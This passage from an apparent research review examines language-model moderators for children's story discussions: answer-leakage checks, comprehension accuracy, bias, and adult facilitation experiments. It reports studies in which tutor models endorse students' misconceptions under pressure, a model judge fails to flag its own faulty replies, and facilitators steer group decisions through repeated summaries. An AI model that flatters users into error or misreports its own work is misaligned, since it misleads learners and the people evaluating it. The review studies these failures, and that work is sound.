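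Once the level is set, the model drafts a reply, and a program with fixed rules compares the draft with the correct solution. The program looks for the answer, intermediate numbers, equations and decisive operations. In a stricter mode, a second model also reads the whole conversation to catch hints that are harmless individually but together reveal the answer. The software sends the draft only if it passes every check that applies. If the draft fails or a check doesn't run properly, the software sends a prewritten reply for that level instead. It records what happened in either case.

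The software opens level 4 only if a teacher's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's own rules permit it for that particular problem. It ignores a learner's claim to have permission. It made the right decision in all 100 test cases. A reading group's software could apply the same rule by ignoring a child's claim that everyone has answered and opening level 4 only when its own list shows an answer from every child.

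### What the release check cost

Kadir tested the check on 599 drafts from Gemini 3.5. Three other runs of Gemini models judged the replies without being told which had been through the check, and a reply counted as a leak if at least two of them flagged it. There were 181 leaks without the check and none with a strict version of it. However, the software replaced 581 of the 599 drafts under the strict version, and the average helpfulness score fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2.

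Because 97 per cent of the drafts were discarded, the test largely compared Gemini with prewritten replies. Kadir also ran a tutor that used only level 1 templates. It had no leaks by the same count and scored slightly higher for helpfulness, at 1.37. A developer who finds that score acceptable may not need a language model to write the replies.

A looser version of the check replaced 505 drafts and left 14 leaks. Almost all of the benefit came from swapping in the prewritten replies. Adding the second model that read the conversation made no reliable difference in this test.

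Withholding the reference answer from the tutor may be a simpler way to reduce leaks. Kadir prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to teach without a reference answer, and it leaked in 19 of 599 cases with no check, while its helpfulness stayed at 1.90. But this tutor also ran on a different model with a different prompt, so the comparison does not show how much withholding the answer contributed.

Kadir then ran a test with 40 new problems and 12 kinds of pressure on each, having fixed and timestamped the design in advance. Leaks fell from 42 to 8 in 480 conversations. This is better evidence than the first test because he could not have adjusted the system to suit the problems. Helpfulness fell by 0.19, a much smaller loss, although 336 of the 800 replies were still prewritten. Seven of the eight leaks had got past the check, and a prewritten reply introduced the other. Six of the eight were on the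 same problem, which supports the suspicion that leaks cluster.

All of these counts come from models judging other models' replies. When three people rated 240 of the replies, a majority found a leak in 32 of 117 replies that had not been through the check and 16 of 119 that had, excluding replies they could not decide on. By their ratings, the check cut leaks by about half, compared with four-fifths by the model judges' ratings. The model judges had flagged only five of the 48 leaks that the people found. The people often disagreed with one another, with kappas between 0.24 and 0.63.

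Zhao, Knežević and Käser reported high agreement, but their judge had an easier task, which was to decide whether a tutor had stated a final answer. Kadir's raters also had to decide whether a hint had given away the decisive step or narrowed the search so far that there was nothing left to work out. People and models agree well on whether an answer was stated but badly on whether a hint gave too much away, and most leaks in a story discussion would be hints of this kind.

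The template tutors had no flags for leaked answers across 394 separate problems, but Kadir calculates that this result is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to 0.76 per cent. At 0.76 per cent, there would be a 26 per cent chance of at least one leak in 40 independent replies.

Good teaching also requires more than a low leakage rate. In Zhang and colleagues' transcripts, teachers identified 738 moments that called for more support and 260 that called for more challenge. Models prompted simply to tutor well tended to give too much support and missed chances to challenge the child. They improved substantially when the prompt explained the trade-off. A check that replaced nearly every draft with "What do you think?" would avoid giving answers away, but children would not get the support they needed in most of those 738 moments.

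### Keeping a record for each learner

Most checks keep no record after a conversation ends. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, propose a lasting record for each learner, called a ledger. The ledger breaks each problem into linked steps and records which results the tutor has revealed, which types of step it has demonstrated, which steps the learner has worked out alone and how many times the tutor has refused to help. It does not store the conversation.

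In one of their problems, a bus travels at 54 km per hour for 3 hours and then at 41 km per hour for 2 hours, and the fare is 7 cents per kilometre. The four steps give 162 km, 82 km, 244 km in total and a fare of 1,708 cents. Before sending each reply, the software works out which steps the learner could complete after reading it. It withholds the reply if those steps include the final answer or make up more than a set share of the steps the learner has not already done alone. At the usual setting of one half, the tutor could reveal 162 and 82, but not 244 as well.

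The rule also covers practice problems. If a learner asks for a full solution to another bus problem with different numbers, the software withholds it. The solution would demonstrate every type of step the homework needs, so the ledger counts the fare as something the learner could then derive.

Muttineni and colleagues tested this with 60 problems and two small models as tutors. Without the ledger, one tutor gave away the method by solving a practice version in 58 per cent of attempts, and the other did so in every attempt. Checks on single replies or single sessions made no difference. The ledger cut the rates to 8 and 18 per cent, and scripted learners who were trying honestly still finished 98 per cent of the problems.

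When learners asked for one step at a time in separate sessions, the ledger did no better than a check that started afresh with each session. Leak rates were 6 and 7 per cent with either method. In a simulation with longer problems and twelve sessions, the ledger cut such leaks from 34 to 25 per cent. A tighter limit cut them to 14 per cent, but weaker honest learners then finished only 86 per cent of their problems, down from 94 per cent.

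In a reading group, the same reply can be safe for one learner and give away too much to another. Suppose Nadia works out 162 and 82 in the group chat and the tutor then supplies 244. Nadia has received one of the two steps she had left, which is within the limit. Owen has worked out nothing and has now seen three of the four steps, but a ledger that tracks only the tutor's replies would count just one. A group version would also have to count what classmates reveal, and the software would have to either write each reply for whichever child had done least or send hints privately.

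### From sums to stories

In the maths tests, a program could search for the answer because the answer was a number. Suppose the key to the kite question is "she felt guilty", and the moderator has three possible replies:

- "Mara felt guilty about what she had done."
- "Her conscience was troubling her."
- "How would you feel if your brother was about to miss his competition because of you?"

A search for "guilty" catches only the top one of these three leaks. The conscience reply paraphrases the answer. The question about the brother shares no words with the answer and looks like good teaching, but it would give the answer away to many eight-year-olds. In a test like the one by Zhao, Knežević and Käser, the judge sees only the messages that the search has flagged, so it would never see the other two leaks.

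Researchers have tried scoring leaks by meaning instead. *WikiHint* (2024) describes a score that compares each word of a hint with the answer and rises when their meanings are close. *HintEval* (2025) reports using a score of this kind to filter 2,500 hints, five for each of 500 factual questions. The filter removed hints that scored above a threshold and left 2,214, so about 11 per cent had scored as leaks. Comparing single words might flag "conscience", but the question about the brother is made of ordinary words and would probably pass.

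*Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) uses a model to decide whether an attempted answer means the same as the correct one. This handles paraphrase better, since "she was sorry" would match "she felt guilty", but it still assumes one correct answer. A child who said that Mara was afraid of being seen would be marked wrong, and the measure would record no harm if a moderator talked the child out of that answer.

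Written definitions of leakage are better suited to discussions of a story. *EduFair-Bench*, the test of AI tutors, counts an equivalent form of the answer as a leak, and also an explanation given before the student has reasoned it through, such as a tutor's account of how sand dunes move. Neagu and colleagues score replies on a five-point scale. A question "so leading the answer is obvious" gets only a three, and a reply gets full marks only if it leaves the thinking to the student. A judge could apply either standard to the question about the brother. But *EduFair-Bench* exempts a tutor who confirms what a student has already said. In a group, that exemption would allow the praise that gave Nadia's answer to her classmates.

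Zhao, Knežević and Käser came closest to a test outside maths and programming, using multiple-choice questions on philosophy, law, economics and health with Qwen2.5-7B. With the basic student, the tutor leaked the answer in 46 per cent of conversations, compared with 14 per cent in maths. The student solved fewer of these questions alone, which explains part of the gap, but among conversations that the student didn't finish first, the rates were still about 70 and 36 per cent. The check-and-rewrite defence cut the 46 per cent to 22, and reasoning first cut it to 7. Moving from numbers to words therefore doesn't make a tutor safer. However, each question still had one right answer out of four, and the program could search for its letter or exact wording.

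Their programming test may be a better guide to how a moderator could give answers away in a discussion. The same tutor gave away a full solution in 76 per cent of conversations with the basic student, often gradually. It began with guiding questions, moved on to fragments of code and finally joined the fragments into a working program. A moderator that keeps summarising what the children have said could give away an inference in much the same way. If one child notices that Mara's brother is upset and another that she keeps looking at the woodpile, the moderator could connect the two in its summary before any child does.

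Explicit questions cause a different difficulty because the answer, here "woodpile", is printed in the story, whereas a word problem doesn't normally include its answer. A release check that blocked the word would stop the moderator from reading the passage aloud, but one that allowed it would let the moderator reread just the sentence containing the answer straight after asking the question.

No published test seems to measure answer leakage on story passages, or in group discussion of any kind. *PATS* (2026) covers a similar subject, with simulated tutoring conversations about the moral of a story. Its questions for expert teachers cover motivation, fit with the student's personality, responsiveness, engagement and empathy. A warm tutor could do well on all five even if it told the student the moral in its first message.

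A proper test would not be hard to design. Researchers could apply the replay method that Zhang and colleagues use for tutoring to recordings of real children's discussions, stopping each recording when some of the group have answered and others have not. The moderator would write the next reply. Several teachers would then judge separately whether a child who had not yet worked out the answer could now give it without thinking, and the researchers would publish how often the teachers disagreed.

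## Tests of accuracy: errors about the text and feedback on wrong answers

A moderator that never gives an answer away can still be wrong about the story, or about what a child has said. In a discussion of Mara and the kite, there are at least five ways this could happen:

- The moderator misstates the passage, for example by saying that Mara's brother found the kite himself.
- It relies on a faulty answer key. The key has "in the shed", so the moderator corrects a child who rightly says "behind the woodpile".
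- It accepts a wrong answer. Ben insists that Mara gave the kite back after the competition, and the moderator tells him he has made a good point.
- It rejects a defensible interpretation, such as the idea that Mara was afraid someone had seen her.
- It explains above the children's level, perhaps by telling eight-year-olds that Mara's remorse outweighed her resentment.

Researchers have directly tested how well models understand stories. The best evidence on the other errors comes mostly from maths, with one student at a time.

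### Getting the story right

Recent models answer most questions about children's stories correctly. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Knowledge Weaver*, tested seven models on FairytaleQA, the collection that Tahir and colleagues' moderator uses. Software searched each story for relevant text and gave the models only what it found. GPT-5.5 matched the answer key on 84 to 89 per cent of questions with the four better search methods, and on 58 and 67 per cent with the other two.

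Many of the errors therefore probably came from missing text rather than misreading. FairytaleQA stories average about 2,200 words, which fits easily into a current model's context, so a moderator given the whole story should do better than 89 per cent. Another model marked each answer against the key, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable answers that the key lacked.

Large language models no longer have serious difficulty keeping track of who has what in a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that large models track people and objects more accurately than human readers do. Complicated situations stopped lowering the models' accuracy at about 70 billion parameters.

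These tests mostly concern what happens in a story. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), FairytaleQA leaves out how a story is told, and a review of 78 benchmarks found that they captured only 27 per cent of narrative tasks well. Perspective was nearly absent from the benchmarks, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a question such as "Whose side is the storyteller on?"

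The survey also describes a test in which models' summaries contained over 50 per cent more plot holes than the human-written originals. Moderators often have to recap a story for a child who is lost, and a model that answers questions well could still give a muddled recap.

### Right once and right every time

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong on another try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 sets of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a set correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in total. The five models averaged 86 per cent.

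If every answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, the figure would be 0.97^16, or about 61 per cent. The actual figure was higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A developer can find the consistent failures by trying each question before a lesson, but this check will usually miss a question that the model gets wrong one time in six.

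None of these figures measures how often models make errors when discussing a text. Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting the mugs in a picture, made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. On the strict measure, the nine best models scored 83 to 97 per cent on text-only questions and 64 to 89 per cent on questions with images. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly while they were writing the test, so ordinary questions should be easier. Adults made mistakes too, answering about 91 per cent of the original questions correctly.

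In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and either answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. A model moderating a discussion could make the same mistake with a fairy tale whose ending the teacher has changed.

Some models also did much worse when they reasoned less before answering. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, lost 18 to 20 percentage points on the strict measure, while GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5. Developers may be tempted to turn reasoning down because a live discussion needs quick replies, so they should test the model at the setting children will use.

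### When the answer key is wrong

Understanding the story doesn't help a model that has been instructed to treat a wrong answer as correct, and good answer keys are hard to write. In a final audit, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 question sets for faults including ambiguous wording and inaccurate reference answers. At least three out of four people had already solved the original question in each of those sets.

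There seems to be no published measure of how often a moderator follows a faulty answer key when the passage contradicts it. The closest experiment is in maths. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave tutors either a correct or a deliberately wrong diagnosis of a simulated student's misunderstanding. The student's later success barely differed between the two conditions. This offers little reassurance, because it suggests that the tutors, mostly small open models, made little use of the diagnosis even when it was right.

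The storytelling tool *ILM* uses its answer key more carefully. Its judge reads the relevant passages alongside the reference answer, and must not require every detail of that answer. If the passages don't settle whether the child is right, it marks the child right. This rule would protect the child who thought Mara was afraid, but it would also accept some wild guesses. The developers have not yet tested it with children. Gemini 3.6 Flash writes the questions and reference answers and also judges the replies, so it could repeat its own misreading of the text when it judges.

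### Agreeing with a child who is wrong

A moderator has to notice a mistake before responding to it. *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (2025) reports 82 per cent accuracy at detecting students' maths errors in transcripts of real tutoring.

Mistakes about a story can be harder to spot. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examines a question that asked children to name one trait of Rose, a girl in an 876-word story, and give a supporting detail. On a scale with a maximum of 1, human markers scored 0.968, the best model 0.734 and GPT-4 0.495. Models often failed to distinguish traits from feelings such as "frustrated" and actions such as "helping". This question had the widest gap between human markers and models in its dataset, so the result is a worst case rather than a typical one.

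A model may also recognise a mistake and then give way. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors in maths, economics, computer science and three natural sciences. A simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student then pressed the tutor to agree. The tutors endorsed the misconception, or blurred the correction, in 14.1 per cent of 4,529 replies. The two models had different weaknesses:

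| How the student pressed the tutor | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Said that notes or a teacher agreed | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked not to be told they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Brought in an advanced idea that didn't apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The true rate may be higher. The same two models judged every reply, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. The researchers settled the 530 disagreements themselves and decided that the tutor had given way in 520 of them. They also checked 98 replies on which the models had agreed and found ten more failures. If the same share of all such replies were failures, the overall rate would be about 23 per cent, though 98 is a small sample.

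Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a student's mention of a wrong answer lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy by as much as 15 per cent. The effect tended to be smaller in more capable models, but the full GPT-4.1 still switched to the answer the student had suggested on 6 per cent of questions.

Neither test used a story or put several students in the same conversation. Three friends who all back Ben may put more pressure on a moderator than Ben could alone. Tahir and colleagues also tell their moderator to say something positive about wrong answers, so it could easily go from encouraging a student to agreeing with him. A moderator could be kind to Ben without agreeing by asking him to find the sentence about when Mara returned the kite.

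### Rejecting a good answer

A model that is too ready to find fault can score well on some tests. Lee and colleagues asked five small open models whether students had made mistakes in maths, and gave them either the latest message or the whole conversation. Seeing the whole conversation raised every model's score on two datasets that contained only wrong answers, but lowered it on a dataset that mixed right and wrong answers. With the whole conversation, the models called 80 per cent of answers wrong, up from 56 per cent with the latest message alone, and recognised 20 per cent of the correct answers, down from 44 per cent.

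The results conflict because a model that called every answer wrong would get full marks on a test with no right answers. Current commercial models are far more capable than the ones tested, so these rates probably don't apply to them. But a test of a moderator still needs plenty of good answers, including unusual ones, to show whether the model wrongly rejects them.

Strict marking can also count good answers as wrong. Lee and colleagues scored the same 2,250 tutoring conversations by different rules. When they required an exact match with the expected answer, simulated students were credited with solving the follow-up problem in 42 per cent of cases. When a model did the marking and accepted paraphrases and evidence of sound reasoning, the figure was 81 per cent, and human markers largely agreed with the model. Answers to "Why does Mara give the kite back?" vary far more in wording than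 answers to a sum.

None of these results shows how often a model would reject a defensible reading of a story. FairytaleQA can't show this either, because its list of accepted answers may omit a good interpretation. Researchers could collect children's answers that several teachers accept but the list omits, then count how often a model acting as moderator tries to correct them.

### Explaining above the children's level

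The closest measurements are of stories that models write, not explanations they give. *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (2026) rated stories for early readers on the Spache scale, which estimates the American school grade a text suits from its sentence length and unfamiliar words. GPT-4o's stories averaged 3.31, about a year too hard for the curriculum, which covered kindergarten to second grade. The best of the smaller models the researchers trained for the task averaged 2.34.

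GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably be better at following an instruction to use simple words. But simple words aren't always enough. "Mara was torn" would score well on a readability formula and still puzzle a child who took "torn" literally.

A good explanation also depends on finding out what the child hasn't understood. Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025), in *TeachLM*, informally tried the learning modes in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's chatbots. They found that the replies were wordy and that, when a student was confused, the models usually rephrased the problem without looking for the cause. If a child hasn't understood whose kite it is, an easier question about guilt won't help them much.

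Sometimes a child understands the feedback but is too upset or annoyed to use it. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) turned published case studies into 923 dialogues in which students refused to work, became distressed, lost focus, struggled with the work or had trouble with other people. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, used at least one of the original case's successful approaches 56 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent when it had to write only the next reply. Other approaches might have worked too, so the remaining replies weren't necessarily bad.

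### Judging the discussion and the children in it

Tahir and colleagues' moderator has to write feedback on each pupil. To do this well, a model must judge the whole discussion, including how much the children listened to one another.

Earlier work used two open language models to score 112 transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade English lessons in Texas. Among other things, the models scored how often pupils built on one another's ideas or supported a claim with evidence. Human raters' scores had already shown that a coaching programme for teachers improved discussion. The best of the models' scores reproduced that result only in part, which makes them an unreliable basis for telling an individual child how she did.

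Software may be able to flag some of the mistakes. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, had several models label 30,300 remarks teachers made in class and give a reason for each label. A separate program used the reasons to predict which labels were wrong. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.83 out of 1. But a label for a teacher's remark, such as "asks for a reason", is easier to check than a comment on what a child has understood.

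Models tend to diagnose pupils' difficulties even when they have too little evidence. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 100 extracts from real maths tutoring and asked what lay behind a pupil's difficulty. Two human raters decided that 21 of the extracts didn't contain enough evidence to tell. For those 21, the models reached the same conclusion only 40 per cent of the time, and 35 per cent of the time they blamed a gap in the pupil's understanding. In one extract, the recording became unclear after the pupil had correctly stated two steps of a division, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

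Ruth wrote nothing about the foreign doctor in "Magic Apples", so a moderator has even less evidence to judge from. It should report that she didn't answer and leave open whether she understood. Developers could enforce this by requiring the model to attach one of the child's messages to every comment and having the software delete any comment without one.

### Whether the child's background changes the teaching

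Zhao and colleagues found the gaps between groups of students in *EduFair-Bench* by testing three small open models, a larger DeepSeek model and GPT-5-mini as tutors. Each tutor taught the same questions to the same simulated student under nine descriptions, two or three each for gender, immigration background, first language and family income. They then compared the lessons in pairs, so a consistent difference had to come from how the tutor responded to the description.

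In maths, the largest differences were in how the tutors broke a problem into steps and whether they gave the student something clear to do next. In chemistry and physics, the tone of corrections varied more. The researchers measured each gap on a scale where 0 means the pairs favoured neither group and 1 means every difference favoured the same group. They treated 0.10 as large enough to matter. The largest gap was 0.28, for the DeepSeek tutor in physics, between native and non-native English speakers. GPT-5-mini's gap on the same comparison was 0.21. When the tutors received only a name, the gaps in physics averaged 0.14.

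These figures are averages of absolute values, so they don't show which group received better teaching. Chance alone would also keep them above zero. By a rough calculation, a tutor that treated everyone alike would still have a gap of about 0.07 over the 150 physics questions that GPT-5-mini taught. The gaps of 0.2 and above are less likely to be due to chance than those close to 0.10.

This work has no comparable figures for reading groups, but developers can easily remove one possible cause. The software could replace each child's name with a letter before the model writes its feedback, then put the names back. A child's spelling and grammar may still suggest her first language.

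### Supplying the passage and adding a second model

Giving the model the passage is the best protection against factual errors. GPT-5.5 scored from 58 to 89 per cent on FairytaleQA depending on the text it received, which suggests how much the passage matters. Having the passage also lets the model reject a wrong answer in the answer key, if its instructions give the passage priority over the key.

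The passage helps less when the model has to judge an answer. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* reports, as an informal observation, that giving models the entire story, more detailed instructions and a prompt to reason led to little improvement on the question about Rose. If a story never explains why Mara returned the kite, rereading it won't settle whether fear is a good answer.

A second model can catch the first model's random errors, but it may share its systematic ones. Cohn and colleagues found kappas of 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the human raters' agreed answers. A majority vote of the three models scored 0.57, no better than the best model alone. Using a newer Gemini model with maximum reasoning didn't help either. The task was also hard for the two human raters, whose kappa was only 0.59 before they discussed their disagreements. However,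 the raters could correct each other through discussion, whereas the vote mostly reproduced judgments the models already shared.

A second model is therefore most useful for checking something narrow, such as whether a drafted reply contradicts the passage. It is much less suited to judging whether a child's interpretation is fair. The moderator could ask the other children that question instead.

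## Experiments with adult groups: when the model speaks and who takes part

The largest experiments on LLM facilitation used adults. In most of them, groups of three paid strangers talked in a text chat, often to reach a decision. None measured reading, but they had hundreds of participants, and two compared groups with and without a facilitator, which Tahir and colleagues did not do. These experiments therefore give the best evidence so far on what happens to a group's talk when a language model joins it.

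### Measuring who takes part

A participation share describes one child's part of the talk. To compare whole groups, researchers often summarize how unequal the shares are with a single number, the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when everyone contributes the same amount and gets close to 1 when one member of a large group does all the talking. For *n* speakers, it is the sum of the differences in contribution between every pair of speakers, divided by *n* times the group's total contribution.

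A moderator can equalise turns and still leave the amount of talk very unequal. Suppose Ruth says 50 words in a discussion, Femi 100, Owen 250 and Nadia 400, for a total of 800. The differences between the six pairs of children are 50, 200, 350, 150, 300 and 150, which add up to 1,200. The Gini coefficient for words is therefore 1,200 / (4 × 800), or 0.375. If the moderator called on each child five times, the Gini coefficient for turns is 0, although Nadia spoke half the words and Ruth about 6 per cent.

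A low Gini coefficient doesn't always indicate a good discussion either. If four children each say "yes" once and nothing else, the coefficient is 0 for both turns and words. The coefficient also doesn't include how much the moderator talks. Its maximum depends on group size (0.67 for three people, 0.75 for four), so it is a poor way to compare groups of different sizes.

### Feeling included without more equal talk

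*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 879 people in groups of three. Each group held three five-minute discussions about how to divide a donation between three charities, with different charities each time. Members each wrote down their preferred split before and after talking. The donations were real and totaled $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went.

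One study compared three models with the same basic prompt. The other used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared groups facilitated under two different sets of instructions with groups that had no facilitator. The first set of instructions was to summarise the discussion, and the second was to look for common failures, such as agreeing without giving reasons, and respond to them.

Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. There was little room for it to do so, because most groups finished close to full agreement anyway. Participants still preferred the discussions with a facilitator, and many said that it had made sure everyone was heard. The record of who wrote what gives little support for this:

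| Facilitator | People's turns | People's words | Model's words | Variance in people's turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 134 | 0 | 2.22 |
| Gemini, told to summarise | 14.0 | 128 | 186 | 2.39 |
| Gemini, told to look for failures | 14.0 | 132 | 120 | 2.14 |
| Gemini, basic prompt | 10.3 | 116 | 539 | 1.75 |
| GPT-5 mini, basic prompt | 10.9 | 100 | 579 | 2.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, basic prompt | 12.4 | 122 | 226 | 2.51 |

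The figures are averages per five-minute discussion, and the bottom three rows come from the study in which every group had a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality as the variance in the number of turns each person took, which is 0 when all three take the same number. It barely differed between the groups with no facilitator and those with either set of instructions. The groups with the lowest variance, 1.75, took far fewer turns, which leaves less room for the numbers to differ.

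However, these groups had hardly any inequality for a facilitator to remove. If each of the 15 messages had come from a member picked at random, the variance in messages per member would have averaged about 3.3. Without a facilitator it was 2.22, so the adults were already sharing turns more evenly than if speakers had been picked at random. The result is therefore weak evidence about a group in which Ben answers everything. It also covers only the number of turns, and the number of words each member wrote could have been much less equal.

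The evidence that people felt more included is also mixed. It comes from the reasons they gave for preferring one discussion to another, but when they rated how far they had felt "heard and understood" right after each discussion, the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more with a facilitator, but their survey has no question about trust.

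The facilitators clearly added text. With the basic prompt, Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote more than 80 per cent of the words in the chat, and people preferred them to Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote less than half as much. A developer who chose a moderator by asking children which one they liked could easily end up with the one that talks most. With either of the two fuller sets of instructions, Gemini wrote much less, and people wrote nearly as much as they did on their own.

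### How a neutral summary can steer a group

The facilitators changed how groups divided the money, although they had no stake in which charity received it. Groups with the failure-spotting facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups with no facilitator, and groups with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. Each discussion covered three charities, so the average share was 33 per cent, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

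Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and nine charities under two facilitators gave them 18 chances to find a difference. That would seriously weaken a borderline result, but both differences had p-values below 0.001, which stay below 0.02 when multiplied by 18 to correct for the number of comparisons.

The researchers based their explanation on the transcripts. The facilitators kept restating the splits people had proposed, including unusual ones, and a number a facilitator repeats can start to seem like the obvious one to agree on. The researchers didn't test this by having a facilitator summarise less, so it remains a plausible guess.

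The same thing could happen with a story. Suppose Ben says Mara gave the kite back because she was afraid that someone had seen her, and Aisha starts to say something about guilt. The moderator writes, "So far we think Mara was afraid of being caught." This is a fair report of what Ben said, but the group now has an official answer, and Aisha has to disagree with the moderator as well as with Ben.

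Measures of agreement or participation don't detect this kind of steering. Parisi and colleagues could detect it only because they had each person's private answer and unfacilitated groups for comparison. A school could collect similar data by having children write down, before and after the discussion, why they think Mara returned the kite. It would be a warning sign if groups moderated by the model kept reaching the same interpretation and groups led by a teacher did not.

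### Deciding when to speak

Many complaints about the facilitators in the charity study concerned interruptions. Among the comments on how the summarising facilitator could improve, 71 were requests for it to interrupt less, but 39 were requests for it to guide the group more actively. A moderator has to decide whether to speak after every message, and there is some direct evidence on how well language models do this.

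Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, showed people and models six-comment excerpts from online forums, formal debates, radio programmes and other discussions. They asked whether a facilitator should step in, either to encourage something or to discourage it. The ten people who completed the task, whom the researchers call experts, were language and communication graduates trained in facilitation tactics, not working facilitators. The six models were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

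Most of the experts chose not to intervene in a large majority of the discussion excerpts. The rates at which they would have intervened to encourage something clustered at about 20 to 30 per cent and 35 to 40 per cent of excerpts. The models chose to intervene much more often. In the 36 excerpts where no expert agreed with the majority of the models, the experts chose "no intervention" in 61.3 per cent of their judgements, compared with 5.6 per cent for the models. The researchers picked these excerpts because the disagreement was extreme, so the usual gap is smaller.

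Many of the cases contained little more than greetings and thanks, or one person telling a long story, and the models mostly identified these as opportunities for encouragement. Though quick to intervene, the models were not good at recognising problems. In one hostile argument about childcare, all ten experts wanted to discourage the behaviour, but three of the six models chose encouragement. Prompts that warned against excessive intervention did not change the models' judgements much.

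Tsirmpas and colleagues then tried a more objective test. They trained small classifiers to predict whether the human facilitator in a real discussion had spoken next, using ModernBERT, a model that classifies text but doesn't generate it. The classifiers' F1 scores for predicting an intervention ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 across five collections of discussions. When a classifier predicted that the facilitator would speak, it was right only 32 to 42 per cent of the time.

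The researchers conclude that the classifiers were more reliable than the language models. This is true in one important respect, predicting when to stay silent, where the classifiers scored 0.57 to 0.71 and one language model, OLMo 2 7B, scored almost nothing. OLMo 2 7B predicted an intervention at almost every opportunity. Its F1 scores for interventions, which give no credit for correctly predicting silence, were 0.40 to 0.53, slightly higher than the classifiers' on four of the five collections. So the training mainly taught the classifiers when to stay quiet, and neither approach could pick out the right moment to speak.

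The task is difficult partly because there may be no single right moment to intervene. Two good teachers listening to the same children might well step in at different points, and a classifier that matched one would score badly against the other. The models also differed in how often they predicted an intervention on this second test, and some almost never did.

All of these models are older than the ones a developer would use now. *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, from October 2026, tried to improve Gemini 3 Flash's timing without retraining it. The researchers first recorded 432 discussions in which the model followed prompts they had written themselves. Other language models then read the transcripts and the participants' feedback and wrote a rulebook for the facilitator. They revised it whenever a model acting as judge preferred the decisions made under the older version.

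The final rulebook has 53 rules, and many of the most successful ones are about waiting. The facilitator should stay silent while messages are arriving quickly or when one person has just asked another a question, and it should wait longer than usual after a controversial claim. When it does speak, it should preferably ask one person one question. Most of these rules would suit a reading group. For example, if Aisha has just asked Ben how he knows that Mara was afraid, the moderator should let him answer.

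The researchers tried the rulebook with 462 new participants, bringing the total across both rounds to 894 adults. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* reports that the facilitator took 24.7 per cent fewer turns and wrote 29.0 per cent fewer words than in the first round. Participants reported less friction and anger, with the average falling from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. There was no statistically significant increase in how heard they felt.

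This is encouraging, but it shows only that one facilitator can talk less than another without annoying people more. The two rounds took place at different times with different people, and neither included groups without a facilitator. All the group outcomes got slightly worse, though none changed significantly. For example, the share of groups that agreed on a valid way to split the money in a negotiation fell from 84.6 to 76.8 per cent. A drop of that size could be chance or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

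The researchers also describe the new facilitator as fairer, because members of the same group gave more similar ratings of how comfortable and included they felt. This doesn't mean they took an equal part, since three people can all be content while one of them does most of the talking.

One limitation they point out is that the judge looked at one decision at a time, and silence is often the safer choice at any given moment. This matters for building a quieter moderator, because one that always made the safer choice might never help anyone.

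### A task where facilitation helped

The clearest success comes from a November 2026 experiment. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose which of three candidates to hire. Each candidate had ten attributes. All members could see four of them, and each member could also see two that nobody else could. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to a different candidate. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups tend to do badly at it because they spend their time on what everybody already knows.

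The facilitator could summarise the discussion, nudge someone who had gone quiet, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. After new messages came in, GPT-5 scored each option from 0 to 100 for how much it would help. If the best score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote the message. The software then threw the message away if anyone had written something in the meantime. This check is simple to build and would stop a moderator from talking over a child who had just started to explain herself.

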